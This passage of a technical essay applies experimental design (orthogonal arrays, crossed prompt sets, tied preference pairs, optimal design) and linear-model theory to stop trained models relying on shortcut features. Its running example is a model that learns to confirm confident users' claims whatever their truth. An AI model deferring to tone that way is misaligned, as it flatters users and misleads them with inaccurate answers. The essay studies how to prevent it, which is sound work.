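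As the last row of the table shows, truth still equals the product $ELP$ after folding, and also $CLF$, $CPQ$ and $EFQ$, because folding flips products of three signs along with truth. A rule based on three nuisance features can therefore still replace checking the claim.

### Strength and its price

An orthogonal array of strength $t$ is a table in which any $t$ columns contain every combination of their levels equally often. The eight-run array has strength two and the folded one has strength three. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, trace the idea to the statistician C. R. Rao in the 1940s. They also relate strength to Box and Hunter's "resolution", which is the strength plus one for arrays built from products of columns. Moving from resolution III to resolution IV removes the aliasing between single factors and pairs of factors.

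For a developer, strength has a simple meaning. Take truth together with any $t-1$ nuisance features. Every combination of those features occurs with a true claim exactly as often as with a false one, so

$$P\big(T=+1 \mid x_{j_1},\dots,x_{j_{t-1}}\big) = \tfrac12.$$

No rule that uses only those $t-1$ features can beat a coin flip, however complicated it is. Once the rule can use $t$ of them, the protection may disappear completely:

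| Runs for seven factors | Strength | Fewest nuisance features that predict truth perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 128 | 7 | none can |

The 64-run design sets truth equal to the product of all six nuisance features, so only a rule that uses all six can do better than chance.

Some arrays replace perfect two-feature shortcuts with a larger number of weaker ones. In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published two-level arrays whose number of runs is a multiple of four but need not be a power of two, including one that fits 11 factors into 12 runs. Lin and Stufken show that in the 12-run array, a third column agrees with the product of two others (or with its reverse) in eight runs, which is a correlation of plus or minus one third. If seven of its columns are used, a rule based on two nuisance features would be right about 67% of the time. In the eight-run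 array, three pairs of nuisance features give rules that are right 100% of the time. The 12 runs also contain all eight combinations of any three factors, so every rule based on two features meets some prompts that contradict it.

With many factors, the price rises quickly. Rao proved a lower bound on the number of runs, which for two levels is

$$N \ge \sum_{i=0}^{u}\binom{k}{i}\ \text{ for } t=2u, \qquad N \ge \sum_{i=0}^{u}\binom{k}{i} + \binom{k-1}{u}\ \text{ for } t=2u+1,$$

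where $k$ is the number of factors. For 50 factors it gives 51 runs at strength two, 100 at strength three, 1,276 at strength four, 2,452 at strength five and 20,876 at strength six. The first two are nearly attainable, with arrays of 52 and 104 runs. A set of 10,000 prompts cannot reach strength six at all.

The strength an array needs depends on how many features a shortcut can combine. Box and Hunter point out that interactions among three or more factors are often negligible when the response varies smoothly, and that in some experiments only two or three of many factors are expected to matter. If at most $t$ factors matter, an array of strength $t$ contains a full factorial design in those factors, whichever they are. But even for industrial experiments, Box and Hunter thought it too strong to assume that an interaction is absent, and preferred to treat its absence as a possibility to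 check as results came in. That assumption seems even less justified for a network with billions of weights, which can easily represent a three-feature rule.

### Every wording with a true and a false claim

The developer needs truth to be unpredictable from the nuisance features, but she has much less reason to worry about whether politeness predicts length. The design therefore doesn't need high strength across all the factors.

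Box and Hunter also describe a second batch that reverses the signs of just one factor. To apply this to truth, the developer keeps the table's eight combinations of nuisance features ("wordings" for short) and writes each one again with the opposite kind of claim. This gives her 16 prompts, as many as in the folded array. Every wording now occurs once with a true claim and once with a false one, so truth is independent of all six nuisance features taken together. Each of the four rules in the earlier table is right on exactly eight of the 16 prompts.

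The argument works for any number of features. If there are $M$ wordings and each appears with both a true and a false claim, a rule that uses only the wording must give the same answer to both prompts in each pair, so it is right on only one. This takes $2M$ prompts whether the wordings differ in six features or 600. Truth would also be independent of wording if 70% of the claims were true for every wording, but a model could then be right 70% of the time by confirming every claim.

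In the opening example of 1,000 prompts, this puts 250 in each of the four cells. The policy that follows the user's confidence now earns 0.50 instead of 0.90. A model that can tell true claims from false ones 80% of the time earns 0.80 by relying on that knowledge, and also using the user's tone would not raise its reward.

The crossed prompt set resembles Genichi Taguchi's method for making products robust. Taguchi separated the factors a manufacturer controls, such as the amount of flour in a cake mix, from those that vary in customers' kitchens, such as oven temperature. He tested every setting of the manufacturer's factors against the same array of kitchen conditions and looked for a recipe that turned out well throughout. According to Lin and Stufken, Japanese industry widely adopted his methods after their development in the early 1950s, and American industry followed. In the crossed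 prompt set, the truth of the claim corresponds to the recipe, and the wordings correspond to the kitchen conditions. Taguchi chose the best recipe at the end, whereas the developer keeps both true and false claims and rewards different behaviour for each.

Crossing leaves the nuisance features confounded with one another. In the eight wordings, $P = CL$, so if a trained model's behaviour varied with politeness, the designer could not tell from these wordings alone whether the cause was politeness or the interaction between confidence and length. More seriously, only eight of the 64 possible wordings appear in training, so a rule could agree with the truth on all eight and depart from it on the other 56.

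A covering array can broaden the set with few runs. It contains every combination of levels for any $t$ factors at least once, but not necessarily equally often. Software testers use such arrays because they need to trigger a bug that depends on two settings only once to find it. To cover all pairs of two-level factors, the number of runs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors. For example, six runs can cover up to ten factors. Every factor is set to minus in the first run, and each factor is then set to plus in a different choice of three of the other five runs. Any two factors are both plus in at least one run, and each is plus in some run where the other is minus. Together with the first run, this gives all four combinations.

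The six-run array alone would be a poor training set. If truth is one of its factors, it has a correlation of either $+\tfrac13$ or $-\tfrac13$ with each of the others, and following a single nuisance feature is right on four runs of six. The array guarantees conflict examples for every shortcut, but not enough of them. Writing each wording with both a true and a false claim fixes this. Nine wordings are enough to cover every pair among 49 nuisance features, so the full set takes 18 prompts. Truth is then exactly independent of all 49 features, and every pair of nuisance settings occurs with both kinds of claim. Nobody would train on only 18 prompts, but the number of factors isn't what makes a design large.

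### Random assignment or exact balance

If a developer sets every feature of every prompt by coin flip, the correlations between features shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows. She might reasonably ask, then, why she should use an array.

If two factors are set by independent fair coin flips, their correlation across $N$ prompts has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$. With 50 factors there are 1,225 pairs, and the largest correlation among them is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero. If only correlations with truth matter, there are 49, and the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. The table gives medians for a set of 10,000 prompts and for 64 environments that each take days to build, such as simulated software projects.

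| Coin flips for 50 factors | 10,000 prompts | 64 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Largest correlation between any two factors | 0.034 | 0.44 |
| Largest correlation between truth and a nuisance feature | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| Score from following that nuisance feature | 51.2% | 65.6% |

For 10,000 prompts, exact balance on single features is hardly worth the trouble, and coin flips can even be better than an array. If the developer repeated the folded 16-run array 625 times, she would have 10,000 prompts but no new combinations of factor settings, and four products of three nuisance features would still predict truth perfectly. If she set the same seven factors by coin flips instead, the strongest correlation between truth and any product of one to six nuisance features would typically be about 0.025.

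Assigning features by coin flip is risky with only 64 environments, and the table understates the risk because it considers one nuisance feature at a time. A weighted sum of 49 random features, plus a constant, has 50 adjustable numbers, and some choice of them almost always predicts all 64 labels correctly. It is much better to build 32 settings and use each one twice, once for each state of the intended feature, so that any rule that ignores that feature scores exactly 50%.

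Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, compared balanced and random designs in simulation. They had two factors of interest, four nuisance factors and batches of 32 runs, and wanted to stop an experiment early if the factors of interest made no practical difference. The balanced design stopped after 1.4 batches on average and the random one after 7.7. Over the full eight batches, the mean squared error of the estimated effects was 0.0080 for the balanced design and 0.0257 for the random one. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance alignment between the two kinds of factor. Chance alignment can't be the main reason for the gap in error, because the random design drew its settings from the whole range between −1 and +1, while the balanced design used only the extremes. The less extreme settings alone triple the error. Yu and colleagues also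 make a theoretical point that doesn't depend on the simulation, which is that no later analysis can separate a factor of interest from a combination of nuisance factors if the two coincide.

The strongest argument for randomisation is that it helps with features that aren't on the list. Yates describes a barley experiment that began in 1852 at Rothamsted, the English research station where he and Fisher worked. Its design was factorial and in one respect ahead of its time, since almost the whole field contributed to every comparison. But each form of nitrogen had its own strip across the field. If the soil improved from one end to the other, the harvest would seem to show an effect of nitrogen even if there was none. Assigning treatments to plots at random makes such a coincidence unlikely, even if nobody knows about the soil.

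Randomisation doesn't make confounding impossible. Yates later pointed out that one useful kind of randomised layout fairly often made the effect of a factor coincide with a difference between diagonally opposite quarters of the field. He first noticed this in 1945, while showing a slide of a 1939 trial. In a note on his 1926 paper, Fisher wrote that experimenters had confused two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of error. Balance mostly helps with precision, and randomisation makes the estimate of error valid.

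Experimenters can also use blocking when they know about a disturbance but don't care about its effect. They divide the runs into groups that share the disturbance and compare treatments within each group. Yates mentions identical twins as natural blocks of two. A preference pair is also a block of two, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The bonus for *confirming* confident users doesn't cancel out, because it also depends on the response, so the prompts still have to be balanced.

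Writers are the obvious blocks in a prompt set. If one team writes the first eight runs of the folded array and another writes the reversed eight, truth equals $CE$ in the first team's prompts and $-CE$ in the second's. A model that can recognise a team's style can then combine style with confidence and expertise to predict truth perfectly. Having each team write both versions of every wording it handles prevents this by making style one more nuisance feature crossed with truth. The recruitment waves in Community Alignment needed similar treatment.

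For most prompt sets, the best choice is probably to combine random sampling with exact balancing. The developer draws, say, 5,000 wordings at random, which covers many combinations of nuisance features and keeps those features nearly independent of one another. She then writes each wording with both a true and a false claim, also drawn at random. This makes the claim's truth exactly independent of the wording, which is where she needs exact independence, and the other features remain approximately independent. She doesn't need an orthogonal array.

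### Features that resist the design

These guarantees are about columns in a table. They carry over to training only if each column describes a feature that the developer has named, can set, and can combine with the others.

Random assignment of claims to wordings protects against unnamed features of the wordings, but not against unnamed features of the claims. If a writer makes false claims by inserting "not" into true ones, the model could learn to correct any user who writes a negative sentence. This could happen even if every wording occurs with both true and false claims, because the false claims are still the negative ones. A developer who notices this can add negation as a factor and write true negative claims ("the Danube does not flow into the Adriatic") and false positive ones. Other differences are harder to remove. False claims are on average less familiar than true ones, and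 a developer who insists on equally familiar claims will have to rely on popular misconceptions, which are an unusual kind of false claim.

Features of a prompt's wording are usually easy to set. Yu and colleagues wrote 16 versions of a request for a mathematical proof, varying where the prompt described the model's role, whether it included formulas, how long it was and how precise the description was. They treated the first two as the factors of interest and the other two as nuisance factors. Features of responses are harder to set, because nobody can make a response slightly more helpful without changing anything else about it. A developer who can't write the text she needs can select it from existing data. Lin and Stufken describe a method for picking a subset of a large dataset that comes as close as possible to a two-level orthogonal array of strength two. The data usually won't contain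 an exact array, and selection can't supply combinations that are missing from the data.

Features often have more than two levels, and reducing them to two can hide a shortcut. For example, a user may be confident, neutral or hesitant, and a model might defer only to confident users. Mixed arrays allow factors to have different numbers of levels. Lin and Stufken give one with 12 runs that balances four two-level factors and one three-level factor.

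Some combinations make no sense, such as a very short message that has to fit a claim, a polite greeting and an account of the user's qualifications. Leaving such a run out of an orthogonal array spoils the balance. Without run 8, for example, truth in the eight-run array has a correlation of $-\tfrac16$ with each of the six nuisance features. In the crossed design, the developer can drop a wording along with both of its claims, and truth remains exactly independent of everything else on the list. She should also do this when a wording suits only true claims or only false ones, such as a message that accurately quotes an encyclopaedia. Training then contains no examples of the dropped wordings, although real users will still send them.

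## Mathematical results on when training gives weight to a shortcut

In a balanced prompt set, a rule that ignores the claim earns no more reward than guessing, but this doesn't determine what the model will learn. A statistician analyzing a balanced experiment computes the effects with a formula whose errors she understands, whereas a developer runs a training algorithm that arrives at one of many functions that fit the data. How much weight that function gives to a shortcut depends on the labels, the loss, the length of training and the features the model can already detect. Researchers have worked out this weight for some simple models, most of them linear.

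### Preference training in a linear model

Moya and colleagues analyse DPO for a log-linear policy,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numerical features of a response and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. Training can change the weights but not the features. Some of the features are intended ones, $\phi_c$, and the rest are shortcuts, $\phi_s$. Only the difference between winner and loser, $\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$, affects the DPO loss, which becomes

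$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi\big),\qquad \tilde\theta=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, and $\tilde\theta_s$ is the weight that training has added to the shortcuts.

At the start $\tilde\theta$ is zero and every pair pulls on the weights with the same strength. The first step therefore moves them in proportion to the average difference $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$. If winners are longer than losers on average, the weight on length rises at once, whatever the reason for the difference. Later steps might undo this, so Moya and colleagues also work out where training settles. They assume that score differences stay small, which lets them replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. Training then settles where

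$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

With one intended feature and one shortcut, the solution for the shortcut is

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The numerator shows two ways a shortcut can gain weight. One is mean bias, $\mu_s$, where winners have more of the shortcut than losers. The other is leakage, $\Sigma_{cs}$, where weight moves from the intended feature to a shortcut that varies with it. Leakage can happen even if winners and losers have equal amounts of the shortcut on average. Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that the shortcut "generically" gets a nonzero weight if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ differs from zero.

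They then consider new data in which the shortcut behaves differently, and split the resulting loss into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ training pairs. The other comes from the weights that training would reach with unlimited data, so collecting more pairs from the same source leaves it unchanged. To a first approximation, the shift in the shortcut changes the model's objective by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tilde\theta_s^\top(\mu_s^{\text{new}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}})$. A shortcut with a large weight does no harm while its statistics stay the same, so developers may not notice it until the model is in use.

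### Tied pairs

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses that differ in their shortcuts, and choose the winner of each pair by coin flip. These pairs go into the ordinary DPO loss like any other preferences. Because the labels are random, the pairs add nothing to $\mu$, and they add only to the shortcut block of $\Sigma$ because the two responses in each pair have the same intended features.

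Suppose that, in one pair, the model scores the response with more of the shortcut higher by 2, which gives that response an 88% chance of winning. Training on the pair raises the shortcut's weight in proportion to 0.12 if the coin picks that response, and lowers it in proportion to 0.88 if the coin picks the other. On average, the weight falls until the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning.

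Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ the variance of the shortcut differences in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ their variance in the tied pairs. If all shortcuts have the same variance and don't correlate with one another, the result is

$$\frac{\lVert\tilde\theta_s^{\text{with ties}}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\theta_s^{\text{without}}\rVert}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

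With 75% ordinary pairs and a variance ratio $\sigma^2/\lambda_0$ of 5, the bound is $0.75/(0.75+0.25\times5)=0.375$, so ties remove at least 62.5% of the shortcut's weight. With 90% ordinary pairs and the same variance ratio, the bound is 0.64.

The proof also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the push towards the shortcuts. With several shortcuts this could fail, but with a single one it always holds, and for one intended feature the two-feature equations give an exact ratio. If the correlation between the feature differences in ordinary pairs is $\rho$, and both have variance $\lambda_0$, the ratio is

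$$\frac{\alpha(1-\rho^2)\lambda_0}{\alpha(1-\rho^2)\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

At $\rho=0.8$, the same mixture cuts the weight to 18% of its former size. Ties help most when the correlation is strong, because ordinary pairs then contain little information about the shortcut's separate effect.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that received a scrambled mixture of intended features and shortcuts. With the shortcuts reversed, a network trained on ordinary pairs chose the better option only about 25% of the time and did no better as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where estimation error dominated.

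They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. The shortcuts were street number, building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details, which were almost perfectly correlated with hotel quality in training (strength 0.99). The training set had 5,000 ordinary pairs, and each test had 2,000.

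| Training data | Shortcuts as in training | Shortcuts unrelated to quality | Shortcuts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, shortcuts in strong contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties, shortcuts following quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The models in the last two rows were trained on the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the ten-point gap between them in the reversed-correlation test. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on that test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

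Surprisingly, the model trained on high-contrast ties did better with reversed shortcuts than with unrelated ones, possibly because it still relied on the shortcut a little. In the reversed test, two hotels of nearly equal quality also have nearly equal shortcut values, so slight reliance on the shortcut rarely changes the choice. When shortcuts are unrelated to quality, two similar hotels can have very different shortcut values, so the same reliance can change the choice more often.

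### Ties or conflict pairs

A developer who knows the shortcut can instead write conflict pairs, in which the better response has less of it. If the two responses are nearly equal in quality and the model's margin is again 2, each conflict pair lowers the shortcut's weight with a force of about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.38 for a tied pair with a random label. However strongly the model relies on the shortcut, a tied pair never has more than half the effect of a conflict pair.

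In an online discussion of the work, its authors gave two reasons for preferring ties anyway. The first is that conflict pairs can target only shortcuts that someone has named and measured, whereas ties act on any shortcut that differs between the responses. An annotator who calls two answers equally good may not notice that one uses more semicolons, but the pair still reduces the weight on semicolons. The second is that ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero, while too many conflict pairs make the shortcut predict the worse response, so the model can learn to avoid it.

 

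The first reason is strong because preference data contain far more possible shortcuts than anyone can list. The second matters less to a developer who follows a design, since she can stop adding conflict pairs once they are as common as matching pairs.

The method changes the dataset so that the correlation is weaker. One reader objected to this, but a developer who builds her own data wants to change the dataset. A more serious problem is that someone has to judge which pairs of responses are ties, meaning equally good. Another reader imagined a case where a quick judge labels the ordinary pairs, a careful judge picks out the ties, and the two make some of the same errors. The authors agreed that ties can't make the model better than the careful judge, though ties can reduce the model's reliance on whatever misleads only the quick judge.

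Suppose a biased judge adds a bonus of $k$ units of quality for each unit of the shortcut. If the judge rates two responses as equal and one has an extra unit of the shortcut, that response is $k$ units worse in true quality. A model that learns to be indifferent between the two learns to give the shortcut the same bonus.

Ties also suit some shortcuts better than others. In the example of the 1,000 claims, confirming and correcting are never equally good when a claim is definitely true or false. The developer could therefore make ties only from open questions, and would have to hope that what the model learned from them carried over to factual claims. Conflict examples are the more direct remedy for factual claims.

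### The exception to the theorem

Moya and colleagues' theorem holds "generically", meaning outside a set of cases with measure zero. In the two-feature formula, the exception is $\Sigma_{cc}\mu_s=\Sigma_{cs}\mu_c$. Labels that depend only on the intended feature can produce this equality, although it would almost never hold if the means and covariances could take any values.

Suppose the two responses in a pair differ by $+1$ or $-1$ in both the intended feature and the shortcut, and the two differences have the same sign in 90% of pairs, a correlation of 0.8. Annotators ignore the shortcut and pick the better response 88% of the time. On average, the chosen response then exceeds the rejected one by 0.76 in the intended feature and by 0.61 in the shortcut. Mean bias and leakage are both present, but they cancel, because the numerator is $0.61-0.8\times0.76=0$, apart from rounding.

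The same result holds for the exact loss, without assuming small score differences. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score that depends only on intended features, and the trained model represents all of those features. The expected log loss on a pair is lowest when the trained model's probability equals the true one. A model with the right weights on the intended features and no weight on the shortcut achieves this on every pair. Other weights could do so only if they gave the same score difference on every pair, which requires the shortcut difference to be an exact linear function of the intended feature differences. Unless the correlation is perfect, then, complete training on unlimited data gives the shortcut no weight.

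The simulations in the paper's appendix fit this analysis. In one, the researchers chose the means and covariances directly, so nothing made the channels cancel. In another, the simulated annotators rewarded the shortcuts. Both produced lasting weight on the shortcuts. In a third, the labels depended only on intended features that correlated with the shortcuts. The shortcuts' weight rose past the predicted value and then drifted down, but was still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for their approximation. One would also expect a gap if the first steps raised the weight and training stopped before later steps had removed it.

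### Where the weight comes from

A correlation leads to lasting reliance only if at least one of the conditions behind this exception fails. For linear models, the possible failures and their remedies are as follows.

| Source of the weight | More of the same data | Balanced data | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect correlation | No help | Remove it | Remove it |
| Shortcut adds information about the label | No help | Remove it | Reduce it |
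| Penalty on large weights, or training that stops early | Helps in some cases | Remove it | Reduce it |
| Labels that reward the shortcut | No help | No help | Reduce it |

When the correlation is perfect, all the data are like the 900 matching prompts, which determine only the sum of the two weights. Adding even a few conflict examples determines each weight separately.

A shortcut adds information when the model measures the intended feature with noise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives the example of two noisy measurements of the same label, one intended and one a shortcut. The best classifier uses both, and it ignores the shortcut only as the noise in the intended measurement goes to zero. Similarly, the model that recognises true claims 80% of the time gains from using the user's tone when tone indicates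 the right answer 90% of the time. Balancing removes the incentive to use tone, provided the model's errors don't depend on tone. Teaching the model more facts would also reduce that incentive.

Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment probably belongs here. They set the noise to 1.0 for the intended features and 0.15 for the strongest shortcut, so the shortcut better predicted the hidden quality that determined the labels, and no amount of similar data could have made it worth ignoring. The hotel experiment is harder to classify. Its labels followed quality exactly, but a small language model had to work out quality from several details in a text, with only one pass over the data, while the shortcuts indicated the answer almost every time.

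### Penalties and early stopping

Developers often add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty makes it cheaper to divide a weight between two correlated features than to give it all to one, since $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$. Take a linear regression in which the true weights are 1 on the intended feature and 0 on the shortcut, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the shortcut gets the weight

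$$\frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the weights are 0.70 on the intended feature and 0.20 on the shortcut. If either $\rho$ or $\lambda$ is zero, the weight on the shortcut is zero.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves the general version for data with many dimensions. It measures reliance on the shortcut by replacing the intended part of an input with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. When the shortcut and intended features correlate, the expected reliance is positive over a wide range of penalties. It is zero if there is no penalty or if the features don't correlate.

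They also prove, under some conditions on the data, that the penalty with the best ordinary test score lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data with the same correlation will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the shortcut. The shortcut does help predict such data, so this isn't a tuning mistake.

Removing the penalty may not be enough in a large model. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model with a very large number of random nonlinear features behaves like a linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when trained without one. This implied penalty is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, so more data of the same kind does help here. They also trained small neural networks without a penalty on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and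 these networks relied on the shortcuts too.

Their analysis makes precise the common idea that networks prefer simple features. It treats a shortcut as simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when a background is blue across the whole image. Their upper bound on reliance on the shortcut grows with the largest variance along any of these directions. When they spread the variation in the backgrounds more evenly across directions, reliance fell.

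Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Nagarajan and colleagues study classifiers whose intended feature determines the label perfectly, so the shortcut adds no information. Suppose the model in the running example correctly represents whether each claim is true, and gradient descent adjusts its score $s=aT+bC$ on the original 1,000 prompts. Early on, all prompts have a similar influence, and $b$ rises because the 900 matching prompts outnumber the other 100. As the model becomes more confident, its errors shrink, so gradient descent makes smaller corrections.

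Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, $b$ settles near $\tfrac12\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx1.10$, while $a$ keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time $t$. The ratio $b/a$ is about 17% at $t=1{,}000$ and 8% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, so a thousand times more training only halves it. The model still answers every training prompt correctly, but the user's tone can determine its answer on an unfamiliar claim, where its evidence about the truth is much weaker than usual. With balanced prompts, $b$ stays at zero.

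To check this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Networks trained on the repeated version relied more on the shortcut, although the repetition added no new images.

### Why repeating conflict examples may not be enough

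If training continues long enough, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which separates the classes by a fixed distance using the smallest possible weights. This solution can rely on a shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more images requires larger weights on the intended features, presumably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the many examples where it matches the label and the intended features for the few exceptions.

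Let $\kappa$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the conflict examples using intended features, divided by the size needed to fit all examples that way. For a shortcut coded $\pm1$, its weight $w_s$ satisfies approximately

$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\;w_s\;\le\;\frac1\kappa-1.$$

With few conflict examples, $\kappa$ is small and the shortcut's weight $w_s$ must be large. At $\kappa=0.04$, for example, $w_s$ is at least 0.6, which is enough to reverse the classification of a borderline example when the shortcut flips. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $w_s$ goes to zero.

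*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that the preference for large margins can make a linear model depend more on the shortcut than on an intended feature that fully determines the label. Models that classify every example by the same margin depend only on the intended feature.

The max-margin solution depends on which examples are in the data, not on how often they occur. A developer who repeats her 100 conflict prompts nine times balances the counts, which removes the early push towards the shortcut, but $\kappa$ stays the same. A large model could still memorise those 100 prompts. She would do better to write 400 new conflict prompts and drop 400 of the matching ones.

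She can get a stronger guarantee by writing every claim in both a confident and a hesitant version. Reversing the sign of the shortcut's weight then leaves the training loss unchanged. If a linear model with a convex loss had a solution with a nonzero shortcut weight, reversing that weight's sign would give an equally good solution. The average of the two would give the shortcut no weight and fit at least as well, with a smaller overall norm. The best solution under a ridge penalty or a max-margin criterion therefore gives the shortcut no weight. If gradient descent starts from zero, the shortcut's weight also stays at zero, no matter when training stops. The two copies of the images had this structure before any repetition.

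Crossing also protects against many weak shortcuts acting together. Nagarajan and colleagues show that if enough features each agree with the label slightly more often than not, their sum alone can separate the training data, and a max-margin classifier gives them substantial combined weight. An auditor might dismiss each one as too weak to matter.

None of these proofs applies to a deep network whose features change during training. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure in such networks, and leave open whether one remedy could address all of them.

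### Biased labels and starting weights

If annotators add a bonus of $k$ for the shortcut, the log loss is lowest when the model gives the shortcut a weight of $k$, whatever the correlation in the data. Balancing the data only helps the model estimate $k$ more accurately. Labeling tied pairs at random reduces the weight but doesn't bring it to zero, because the annotators' bonus still affects the labels on all the other pairs.

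The theorems about DPO concern $\tilde\theta_s$, the *change* in the shortcut's weight, so when that change is zero, the model keeps any reliance it learned in pretraining. In the log-linear model, balanced data with correct labels would leave a pretrained tendency to defer to confident users unchanged, and tied pairs would pull the weight back only to its starting value. Moya and colleagues show that the same mathematics covers a reward model whose weights start at zero, and in that case balanced data does lead to no reliance on the shortcut. A developer who uses DPO on a model that already defers may need more conflict pairs than pairs in which the shortcut favors the correct answer.

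## Optimal design for choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer often has a large pool of prompts and responses but can pay annotators to compare only some of them. Optimal design, a branch of experimental design, offers a way to choose which ones. The developer picks a measure of how precisely the data will determine a model's weights, and an algorithm finds the comparisons that score best on it. Several research groups have applied the idea to preference data since 2024, nearly all of them to reduce the number of labels they need. The chosen comparisons may also reduce reliance on shortcuts, depending on the measure.

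### How much a comparison reveals

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\theta$. For pair $i$, let $z_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features, so that the first response wins with probability $p_i=\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$. The information matrix for a set of Bradley-Terry comparisons is

$$M(\theta)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top,$$

and its inverse gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimated weights. A comparison is informative if the responses differ a lot in their features and the outcome is uncertain. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even match, 0.105 when one response leads by two points and 0.018 when it leads by four.

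A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Take the claims from the running example as preference pairs. If the outcome is equally uncertain in every pair, and truth and confidence have correlation $\rho$, the matrix per pair is, up to a constant,

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det V=1-\rho^2,\qquad V^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\rho\\-\rho&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

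At $\rho=0.9$ the determinant is 0.19, so the variance of each weight is $1/0.19$, or about 5.3, times what it would be without the correlation. The developer would need roughly 5,300 such pairs to match the precision of 1,000 balanced ones. Most of the uncertainty is about how to divide the weight between the two features, since the variance is 1.05 for the sum of the weights and 20 for their difference.

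The original 1,000 claims have a correlation of 0.8. If the developer can label only 200 pairs and picks them at random, she gets about 20 conflict pairs, and each weight has 2.8 times the variance it would have in a balanced design. A D-optimal selection takes all 100 conflict pairs and 100 of the others, which removes the correlation.

G-optimality starts from predictions instead of weights. It minimises the largest value of $z^\top V^{-1}z$, the variance of the predicted score difference, over all pairs in the pool. With the claims in their original proportions, this variance is 1.1 for matching pairs and 10 for conflict pairs (in the units of the matrix above). The average, weighted by how often each pair appears, is 2. It always equals the number of weights $d$, because

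$$\sum_i \pi_i\, z_i^\top V^{-1}z_i=\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}V)=d,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of the labelling budget that goes to pair $i$. The largest variance therefore can't be lower than $d$.

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, in linear regression, D-optimal designs reach this minimum, so the two criteria select the same designs. This is because a D-optimal design leaves no pair with above-average variance. If one remained, shifting a little of the budget to it would raise the logarithm of the determinant. For the claims, half the pairs are conflict pairs at the D-optimum, and every variance is 2.

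*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to lists of several answers that a person ranks together. It also showed that there is an optimal design that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different lists, however large the pool is. With 50 features ($d = 50$), the limit is 1,275 lists.

Optimal design also handles feature combinations that make no sense better than an orthogonal array does. The developer can list only the combinations that someone could actually write, and the algorithm then finds the best set from that list.

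### Aiming at the shortcut weights

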